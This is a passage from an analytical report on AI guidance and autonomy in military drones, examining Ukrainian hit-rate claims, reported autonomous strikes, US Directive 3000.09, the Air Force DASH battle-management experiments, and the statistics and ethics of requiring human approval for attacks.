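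A guidance module consists of a small camera and computer. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one that costs about $50–100. The pilot flies by hand until a target appears on the screen, then switches on the guidance. One program follows the target from image to image while another flies the drone towards it. The attack continues even if the link to the pilot fails, though with some systems the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly while the link works. Bondar says in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

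Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot with the call sign Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away and said the strike would have been impossible without guidance. But terminal guidance does not help a pilot who loses the video feed before choosing a target. Some systems can hold a drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, in the hope that the feed returns on the other side.

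Terminal guidance lets a drone attack without a link after the pilot has approved the target. The pilot is in the loop for that choice, much like a soldier who fires a fire-and-forget missile, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover a kilometre, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the target.

Target selection is a different function, in which software searches the scene and selects something in it to attack, possibly something no person has seen. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes such capabilities as more expensive and slower to develop, because they need new algorithms, a lot of computing power and long testing.

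The boundary is less clear in the air. Mex's system had learned to recognise motorcycles and cars, and Mex said the system would adjust to a car after the pilot marked only a rough point during the approach. If two cars were close together, the software could end up choosing between them.

### The estimate of 70–80%

Bondar estimates that guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, an army needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit.

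| | Success rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control, Bondar's main estimate | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Manual control, highly skilled pilots, also from Bondar | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Terminal guidance, Bondar | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

The implied gain is between 3.5 times (70/20) and 8 times (80/10), but Bondar writes that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits only the bottom of that range. Bondar also says that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine, a 4- to 9-fold reduction. These figures are probably rounded impressions from different conversations, since figures from a single set of records would match.

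The figures come from interviews that Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, held with dozens of officials, soldiers and manufacturers. Bondar reports that several interviewees from different organisations "agreed that these figures are correct". The paper gives no count of launches and hits. Some interviewees make the systems, so they had a reason to be optimistic, and the interviewees' agreement is weaker evidence if they had all already heard the same number.

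In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that AI-guided FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80%. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* presents this figure as a prediction. By March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), developers claimed to have achieved 80%, while the commander of a National Guard drone unit reported mixed results from testing.

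The same official gave a much higher figure for manual drones than Bondar's main estimate. In a Reuters report reprinted by Euromaidan Press, the hit rate is 30–50% for most FPV units and as low as 10% for new pilots. A rate of 70–80% would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times the rate for most units. Bondar's figures for ordinary and highly skilled pilots cover a similar range, so the two sources may differ mainly in which pilots are taken as typical. Reuters had also reported earlier, in an article reprinted by the Kyiv Post, that FPV hit rates were falling as jamming increased.

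Guidance was still rare when Bondar collected these estimates. Ukraine is known to have ordered about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million in total, although Bondar thought the true number of guided drones might be much higher. Breaking Defense calculated that if half of the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 had guidance, their killing power would "easily" increase twelve-fold. That seems far too high, because if half of a fleet becomes four times as effective and the other half stays the same, the fleet gets 2.5 times as many hits.

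### How much of the gain could come from beating jammers

The overall success rate is the share of drones that get past jamming multiplied by the share of those that then hit. According to Euromaidan Press' summary of the Forbes report, jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target. If exactly half get through and 30% of those hit, the overall success rate is 15%, in the middle of Bondar's range.

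If onboard guidance only prevented jamming from stopping drones, it would then double the hit rate to 30%. To reach 75%, the software would also have to fly the drones much better than the human pilots it replaced. Alternatively, jamming might have been stopping 80% of drones, and the other 20% might have hit their targets 75% of the time.

Bondar describes FPV drones as hard to fly, especially for a tired pilot who fears a counterattack, and says soldiers can learn to use the onboard guidance in less than a day. The guidance should therefore help a novice in a heavily jammed sector a great deal and a skilled pilot in a quiet sector only a little, so no single multiplier can describe its effect in both cases.

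### Why this is not a controlled comparison

In the simulator experiments, researchers gave people the same mission at each level of automation, but nobody did this in Ukraine. A unit might keep its guided drones for tanks in open fields and send ordinary ones after soldiers in a wood. The guided drones would then perform better even if the software made no difference. They could also perform worse if commanders saved them for the most heavily jammed targets. The drones also differ in size, camera and radio, and their pilots differ in experience.

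Hit rates also leave out how many hits it takes to destroy a target. Bondar writes that current systems hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point, and might damage the tank without destroying it. A skilled pilot who can choose where to hit may need fewer hits to destroy each tank.

The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. In a hypothetical launch of 100 guided drones, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot finds a target. The other 60 lock on, and 45 of them hit. The success rate is 75% for the guidance and 45% for the mission. A manufacturer would naturally quote the first figure, but a commander deciding how many drones to send needs the second.

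A proper trial would not be difficult by the standards of this war. One unit could fit guidance modules to a random half of its drones, fly all of them against whatever targets came up, and count every launch. By the formula applied earlier to the MIT strike experiment, about 40 flights in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 40% to 70%. Ukraine uses millions of drones, so it could repeat the trial in many sectors to find out where guidance helps most.

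The exact multiplier may not matter much for procurement. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reports an estimate by Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at the government's defence technology cluster Brave1, that simple AI targeting adds about $150 per drone. A basic attack drone can cost as little as $400. At those prices, guidance lowers the cost per hit if it raises the success rate by more than 37.5%, for instance from 40% to above 55%. Even the smallest gain in the published estimates, 1.4 times, would just about pay for the module.

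### Early failures against moving targets

Onboard guidance failed for many pilots. Euromaidan Press' 2025 article on AI drones quotes Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, who called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it performed poorly against vehicles driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commanded a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see.

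This is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' accounts. The makers of one system told Bondar that it could hit targets moving at up to 64 km/h, and Bondar gives a figure of 80 km/h for another. Those figures may be accurate for a truck on a flat, open road, where some soldiers said the software worked best.

Poor products and poor training made things worse. Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, said that AI-guided drones were first used on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest had collapsed by June. He said another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and units that set them up badly concluded that guidance in general did not work. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, but his account is plausible, so bad installation probably caused some of the early failures.

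Many units preferred to counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is simpler than onboard guidance and keeps the pilot in control all the way to the target. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, judged these drones far more effective than AI-based targeting at the time. A fair assessment of terminal guidance would therefore compare it with a cable as well as with an ordinary radio link.

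By September 2026 the software had improved. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes what the ministry calls the first large test under a single scenario. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

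The test is better evidence than an interview because every company faced the same task and the ministry had fixed the criteria. But three attempts per system are too few to establish a hit rate. A system that hits 60% of the time has a 65% chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts, and if all seven systems were that good, six or more would pass about 23% of the time. The ministry mentions neither jamming nor a comparison group of manual pilots. The test shows that several companies' systems can hit a moving vehicle without a pilot, which pilots had doubted a year earlier, but it doesn't show how much better the software is than a pilot.

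The ministry also says successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of the year and September. This is a count of hits, so the increase could come from using ten times as many guided drones with no change in accuracy.

### The mid-range campaign of 2026

Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of onboard guidance on FPV drones to 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes well behind the front. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, says the aim is to cut off most supplies to Russia's front-line forces, and that success still depends mainly on the pilots.

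The best-known of these drones is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 investigation, describes it as a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan that costs $6,000 and carries 4.5 kg of explosives. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in May that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 km between February and April.

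A defence source told Janes, a military intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. That is about 110 a day, at a total cost of roughly $60 million. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives the drone's range as more than 200 km. Rozouvan describes the targets as inside Russia, but the France 24 investigation follows Hornets over occupied Ukraine, including the edge of Mariupol, so the 10,000 figure may cover drones used in both areas.

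The number of launches does not show how many Hornets hit anything. The only published success rate, "above 80%", comes from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. Russian commentators have no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a Ukrainian weapon, though some wanted to embarrass the makers of Russian jammers. The people who run the channel also hear about the drones that arrive, but may never hear about those that crash on the way. Videos from Ukrainian brigades are biased towards successes too, because units choose which strikes to publish.

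There is better evidence that the campaign as a whole is hurting Russia. The Russian military blogger Alexander Kharchenko admitted that logistics were "seriously disrupted" and that roads 50 km from the front, which had been easy to patrol, were now under attack. But onboard guidance is only one of several possible reasons. Russian sources also say that the Hornet is nearly silent, that its control signal blends in with civilian wifi traffic, and that Russian drone detectors do not cover its frequencies. Hornets flown entirely by hand might have done much of the same damage.

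### Who authorises a strike

Ukrainian officials consistently say that a person decides whether to strike. "A human still makes the decision to carry out a strike," according to the defence ministry's announcement of the September test. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) translates what seems to be the same statement differently, saying of AI that "the decision to employ it is made by a human". This is a weaker assurance, because someone who sends a target-seeking drone to a stretch of road has decided to employ AI but has not decided which vehicle it will hit.

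The claim that a person decides is easy to believe for FPV drones with terminal guidance, because the pilot has to mark the target. It is less clear for mid-range drones. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, the ministry explains that an operator first flies the drone to a designated area. Onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting, recognise military equipment, mark it and guide the dive. That account includes no step in which a person approves the specific target.

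George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the Hornet can recognise a Russian truck and select it as a target without any connection to the pilot, but also said that the exact role of AI is unclear. Perennial Autonomy would not comment on the piloting system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer the journalists' questions. The published videos show a red square around a truck, which would look the same whether the pilot drew it, the software drew it and the pilot approved, or the software acted alone. On the ten-level scale, the Hornet might be anywhere from level 4 to level 10, and might move between levels during a flight when the link drops.

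Russian accounts are no more helpful. A Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass said that most of the drones fly pre-programmed routes, while operators actively control some of those sent after valuable targets. The drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told Russian state television in July that the Americans had handed the choice of target entirely to software. By October, he was saying in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) that the Hornet had no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognising objects. The two statements may be compatible, since a simple preset algorithm can still pick a target.

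Ukraine has tried full autonomy at least once. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing *New Scientist*, reports that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that the drones killed two Russian soldiers. It adds that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Yet Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently. Perhaps the rules make an exception for tests, or perhaps practice already goes beyond what they allow.

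The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that does not need human approval for each drone it intercepts. Waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths, and the incoming drones have nobody on board. According to the same article, approval can become a formality in other uses. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate, or about 71 an hour around the clock.

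Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

### Evidence of strikes on the wrong target

There are no public figures for how often Ukraine's guided drones hit the wrong target, or for how many civilians or friendly soldiers they have killed. This doesn't mean such strikes are rare. If 1% of 10,000 Hornets hit the wrong vehicle, that would be 100 wrong strikes in three months.

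The available evidence is mostly indirect. Volkov's example of the puddles shows that recognition software has made mistakes in the field. Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse it, while the Ukrainian ministry says its systems can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface and heat. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that AI targeting suited fixed, valuable targets 40–120 km away, partly because the risk of friendly fire was lower there. She said units generally avoided using it near the front. A low number of friendly-fire deaths might therefore reflect caution about where to use the software more than its accuracy.

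The mid-range campaign has moved the risk from friendly troops to civilians, who also use the roads behind the Russian front. Bondar reports that one Ukrainian system can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, presumably because soldiers travel in them. Software that correctly identifies a van can't determine whether it is carrying soldiers or civilians, but a pilot who has watched it leave a military depot might know.

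Russia says that such mistakes are happening. Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*, reports on state television's website that Hornets use AI to target civilian sites and buses. But its source, Kuzyakin, is quoted as saying only that a Hornet could hit a bus, even one carrying children, and he names no incident. The danger is real, but a remark from one side's weapons designer is weak evidence that such strikes have happened.

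The best-documented civilian deaths involve a Russian drone. On 6 July 2026 an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported the case in *The New York Times* (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*), and Meduza summarises the evidence. Ukrainian investigators found a camera and a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a site such as a petrol station, where it picks its final target, for instance a propane tank. The evidence comes from one side of the war, but the missing antenna is hard to explain if a pilot was steering.

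Even so, the Zaporizhzhia deaths may not have resulted from misidentification. If the investigators are right, a person chose to attack a petrol station, and the drone then found the kind of object it had been trained to recognise. A pilot watching live video could have seen the people there and either turned the drone away or attacked anyway.

Counting errors is difficult partly because a drone that has lost its link sends back no picture of what it hit. After the 2024 test near Bakhmut, people had to fly other drones over the area to see what the autonomous ones had destroyed. They concluded it was "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. A unit that does not make this second flight, or makes it after someone has removed the bodies, may never learn that it struck the wrong people.

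## How test results enter decisions about autonomy

Ukraine put onboard guidance into mass use while its accuracy was still disputed. An armed force under less pressure can ask for evidence first. The US military has a written policy for doing so, Directive 3000.09. The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments show how hard such evidence can be to interpret.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the 2012 version. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define an appropriate level. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version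 does neither as well.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target.

| Who selects the target | Directive's category |
|---|---|
| A person, including one who approves a target that software has proposed | Semi-autonomous |
| Software, while a supervisor can stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Software, with no supervisor | Autonomous |

Management by consent is therefore semi-autonomous, and management by exception is a kind of autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as an operator chooses what to attack.

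An operator can also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, is too general. By this test, a Ukrainian FPV drone is semi-autonomous if its pilot marks a lorry before the guidance takes over. A drone that flies to a stretch of road and attacks any military lorry it finds there is autonomous, even though a person chose the road.

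### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

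Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit the exemption for defensive weapons, although both have destroyed aircraft with people on board. Senior officials therefore might never review the kind of system with the best-documented record of grave errors. The exemption makes sense for incoming missiles but is harder to justify where many friendly aircraft are flying.

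The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. It presumably would not cover software such as Maven, which helps officers find targets but does not fire weapons, even if officers approve nearly all of its recommendations.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic criticise the directive for leaving the "appropriate level" of judgement unclear, and the clinic also objects to the waiver. The vagueness has a practical advantage, because intercepting a missile and attacking a building require different amounts of judgement. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a weapon fails the standard.

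The directive appears to have remained in force through 2026. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating its definitions. Meanwhile, pressure to move quickly has grown. President Trump told the military in June to speed up its adoption of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a December memo meant to get it established. As a result, more weapons may reach the reviewers, with less time to test each one.

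### What the tests must show

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, is unlikely to fail badly, and attacks only within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop the attack or request more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't send that request, so under this rule it would have to stop the attack.

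The tests also cover the operators. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that its interface is easy for trained operators to understand and gives clear feedback on the system's status, and that training has prepared operators to use their judgement. These requirements address several failures that contributed to the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It tasks the under secretary for research with overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not state any. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The policy therefore explicitly allows a trade-off between success and error, and leaves officials to decide how many errors are acceptable.

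### Three rounds of DASH

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) tested decision-support software for battle managers, the people who match aircraft and weapons to problems during a fight. In each round, companies and an Air Force team had about two weeks to build a tool. The software only suggested options, so DASH did not compare management by consent with management by exception.

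The first round took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers had to work out what they could do about something that appeared on the battlefield, such as attacking or rescuing it. They always worked without the new tools first, then used them in similar scenarios. With the tools, decisions took a seventh as long on average, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Some of the gain in speed could have come from practice in the earlier scenarios.

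The second round, in July and August, involved choosing the best weapon for a target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. In the third round, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel had to produce whole plans, or "courses of action", for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. The results of this round attracted the most attention. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans produced by people.

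| | Speed | Number of options | Share that were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Decisions seven times faster with software | Three times as many valid solutions | Software and people made errors at similar rates |
| Round 2 | 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | 10 from software, 3 from people | About the same for software and people; 70% for one tool |
| Round 3 | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 minutes for people | No count published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

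The option counts for the second round come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who worked on the project. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses them to calculate that the software produced plans 400 times as fast. The Air Force claims in its announcement that the software produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. These figures probably measure different things, since General Claude's example gives only about three times as many options.

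Henley writes for the Air Force's public affairs office, and none of the three announcements gives the number of participants or explains how the judges decided whether a plan was viable. The results are therefore less informative than those of the smaller MIT experiments, whose methods were described in detail.

### Why machines could beat planners and still produce bad plans

General Claude told reporters that the AI's plans in the second round "weren't necessarily completely viable". The 97% figure comes from a later round with a different task, so the remark does not contradict it. General Claude did not say what share of the plans had failed. If 30% failed, as with one tool in the second round, the software could still have been as accurate as people, who also made mistakes.

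The 97% figure applies only to the best of several tools. Choosing the best result after the test makes the software look better than it is. Suppose seven tools each produced 30 plans, and every tool had a true viability rate of 85%. The best score would still average about 93%, purely by luck. A commander who had to choose a tool before the test could not count on getting the one that did best.

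That tool also had a lot of human help. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the tool's developers had reformatted all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet in the briefing material. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of documents before the test. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that "the computer does not forget", whereas people forgot things under pressure.

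The human score of 48% probably understates how well planners do in their normal jobs. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their usual work. Most had trained for air operations, but some tasks involved space, cyber or electronic warfare, and one participant was a junior airman with two years' training. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their normal networks and data. The comparison is good evidence that software can help with an unfamiliar problem under time pressure, but weak evidence that it plans routine air strikes better than an experienced crew.

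In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude's example of a bad plan was one that used an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. The third round could not fully test whether the developers had solved this problem, because the simulation did not include weather and the organisers announced its effects, such as closed airfields, by hand. Ohlund reported that nobody had observed hallucinations in that round, but a plan based on real data can still be unsuitable for the weather.

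The headline speeds leave out the time it takes to check the plans. If a battle manager spends 30 seconds on each of ten plans, choosing one takes just over five minutes, including the eight seconds the software needs to produce them. That is about three times as fast as the 16 minutes people needed on their own, which is useful but far from a 400-fold improvement. Checking 300 solutions to one problem would take 50 minutes at ten seconds each, so a tool that produces that many also needs to select a few to show.

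The third round's headline figures compare software alone with people alone. They do not show how often a person working with the software ended up with a viable plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. If people could reliably complete those plans, the mixed team would outperform both people and software. If they trusted the plans too much, the team could do worse than the best tool alone. A proper test would give matched problems to people, software and mixed teams, and count how many of the plans each finally chose were viable.

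Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force ran more experiments in 2026. In May, while the analysis was still under way, Ohlund spoke of a "significant acceleration in decision-making speed" (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In a later round, a member of the Space Force led a crew that included Air Force battle managers (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

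### Deciding one function at a time

The Air Force divides producing an executable plan into 13 steps, one of which is generating courses of action. A good test result on that step supports giving software a large role in it, but does not show that software should also choose the plan or order the attack.

An armed force could therefore decide on autonomy separately for each function, as the MIT researchers did when they divided the work in OPS-USERS between the operator and the planner. It would need to know whether software or a person performs the function better, how bad a mistake would be, and whether somebody could catch it in time. The table applies these questions to an imaginary strike drone.

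| Function | Effect of a mistake | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the route | Usually delay, sometimes a crash | Full autonomy |
| Choosing where to search | Missed targets | Software plans, and a person can redirect it |
| Labelling vehicles | A wrong label could lead to a wrongful strike | Software proposes a label and a person confirms it |
| Suggesting a weapon | A wasted shot or excessive damage | Software offers a few options |
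| Deciding to attack | Possibly irreversible deaths | Consent, unless there is strong evidence for something else |
| Steering to the chosen target | A miss, or damage nearby | Software, after a person has chosen the target |

Test results could change these starting points. If a controlled trial confirmed Ukraine's reported hit rates, they would be a strong argument for letting software steer a drone to its target. They would not justify letting software decide whether to attack, because a drone that steers accurately can still hit the wrong vehicle.

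The functions also affect one another. If software labels vehicles and then chooses which to attack, a single mistaken label can lead it to choose the wrong target. A person who approves the attack based on the label would not catch the mistake. Testing each function separately would not reveal this weakness, so a force would also have to test the complete system.

### How much success is worth one wrongful strike

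Even perfect test results might not settle whether a drone should need human approval. Suppose a force tests drones with and without this requirement on the same kind of mission.

| Per 100 missions | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60 | 75 |
| Wrongful strikes | 1 | 2 |

Veto produces 15 more successes than consent and one more wrongful strike. It is therefore better only if *w*, the number of successes that one wrongful strike cancels, is less than 15. The MIT simulator's value of 1 clearly favors veto, but a value of 50 would favor consent.

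Choosing *w* is a value judgement, so people who accept the same test results can still disagree about it. Suppose also that every five successes save one soldier's life and every wrongful strike kills four civilians. Switching from consent to veto would then save three soldiers and kill four civilians. A person who counts all lives equally would keep consent. A commander who puts the lives of the force's own soldiers first might switch. Someone who believes that killing a bystander is much worse than failing to save a soldier would keep consent even if the switch saved ten soldiers.

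The value of a success also varies. If destroying 60 vehicles is enough to stop an attack, destroying another 15 adds little, but in other cases the defence might collapse without those 15. A wrongful strike could also have effects far beyond the deaths it causes, for example by turning an ally or a local population against the force. Choosing a single number for *w* is useful because it makes people state how they weigh these things, but the number is not a measurement.

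Officials already make this judgement whenever they approve a weapon, whether or not they write it down. If they stated a figure, others could at least object to it and see which disagreements more testing could resolve. If everyone involved puts *w* above 30, for example, there is no need to establish whether the break-even point is 12 or 18.

### Why small trials cannot measure rare errors

The break-even figure of 15 also depends on each arrangement's rate of wrongful strikes, which tests measure much less well than the rate of successes. If the true rate under veto is 2%, a trial of 100 missions has a 13% chance of producing no wrongful strikes and a 14% chance of producing four or more. If the rate under consent is one per 100, a trial with no wrongful strikes under veto would make veto look better on both measures, while one with four or more would cut the break-even figure to five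 successes or fewer.

A test without errors can be particularly misleading. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 trials and a true rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so a clean record is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. That rate would mean about 300 wrongful strikes in 10,000 missions. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after *n* trials without an error is 3/*n*.

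| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Comparing two low rates takes even more trials. A force would need about 2,300 missions under each arrangement to reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%, by the formula applied earlier to the MIT strike experiment. That many missions is feasible in a simulator but very expensive with real aircraft.

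These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the missions the weapon will fly. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times is not the same as testing 3,000 different situations. Earlier results can also become irrelevant if an enemy learns to disguise vehicles or the software changes. The directive requires weapons that developers can reprogram quickly, which helps them correct mistakes, but every substantial update weakens the evidence collected on the previous version. It also requires further testing after a change, but monthly updates would leave little time for thousands of trials.

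Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose they show a drone's software 500 buses, and it wrongly selects 10 of them, or 2%. If one in 50 vehicles on the real road is a bus, the software would wrongly select a bus about once in every 2,500 vehicles. Measuring this rate with ordinary traffic would take many thousands of vehicles. But this method covers only the dangers the testers thought of. Nobody testing Patriot seems to have anticipated the combination of faults that led to the loss of the Tornado.

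Records from actual use can fill some of the gaps, and the directive requires officials to set up monitoring before a weapon enters service. But a force can count wrongful strikes only if it investigates what it hit. Until it has enough of these records, it could grant autonomy in stages, beginning where few civilians are present and a mistake would do less damage.

### When the law rules out the trade

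The law of war judges each attack separately, so lawful attacks cannot make up for an unlawful one. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and it requires attackers to take feasible precautions. A score averaged over 100 missions does not show whether any particular strike met these rules.

A higher error rate does not by itself make a veto system illegal, because an honest mistake is not always a violation. The duty to take precautions is more likely to determine whether the system is legal. A commander who has time to ask for approval, and knows that doing so prevents wrongful strikes, would find it hard to argue that this precaution is not feasible. That argument is easier to make when missiles are seconds away. The law could therefore rule out a veto system for attacking lorries but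 permit one for defending a base.

Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior approval. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, and a commander can forbid a legal attack. These limits need to be applied before calculating the break-even point, which applies only to the options that remain.

### The case against required approval

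People who oppose a general requirement for human approval argue that delays also cause deaths. A base under attack may lose people while an operator works through a queue of targets. The approval rule that the Air Force imposed on Patriot units in 2003 carried this risk. Requiring approval also gives the enemy another reason to jam the radio link.

A similar argument applies to the whole battle. Officers on the DASH project described faster decisions as the advantage on which others depend. If only one side's weapons must wait for approval, that side may lose the battle, and with it any chance to protect civilians in the territory it was defending. This argument is strongest when the opponent is faster and speed decides the outcome. An ambush or a missile attack may last seconds, but planning a strike on a bridge can usually wait a few minutes.

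A force can also reduce some of the delay while still requiring approval. A commander can approve a whole formation of tanks in advance, which counts as a human choice of target under Directive 3000.09. Better displays and software that fills in routine details can make approval faster. Before concluding that requiring approval lowers the success rate too much, a force should compare veto with the fastest version of consent that still works well.

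### The case for keeping approval whatever the tests show

Some supporters of human approval give a practical reason for it. General Claude said that people would have to check AI plans "for the foreseeable future" because some of the plans did not work. Better software could remove that reason, and General Claude expected the error rate to fall. But the general also gave a reason that does not depend on the error rate, which was that someone would always have to decide, at some point, that an action was the right thing to do.

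On this second view, people should make decisions to kill because they can understand what a death means and can be held responsible for causing it. If software chooses the wrong target, it may be unclear whether to blame the commander, the programmer or the official who approved the weapon. This objection would still apply even if tests proved that software made half as many wrongful strikes as people did. Such a result should make someone willing to give up human approval if they value it as a way of preventing mistakes, but not if they consider it a moral requirement.

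If a weapon is safer without human approval, requiring approval means accepting deaths, including civilian deaths, that the force could have prevented. A supporter of the requirement can reply that societies accept avoidable harm elsewhere. Courts give defendants a trial even though trials are slow and sometimes reach the wrong verdict, and few people would replace judges with a program merely because it made fewer errors. But the comparison is imperfect, because a delayed trial rarely leaves anyone under fire, while waiting for approval to use a weapon can.

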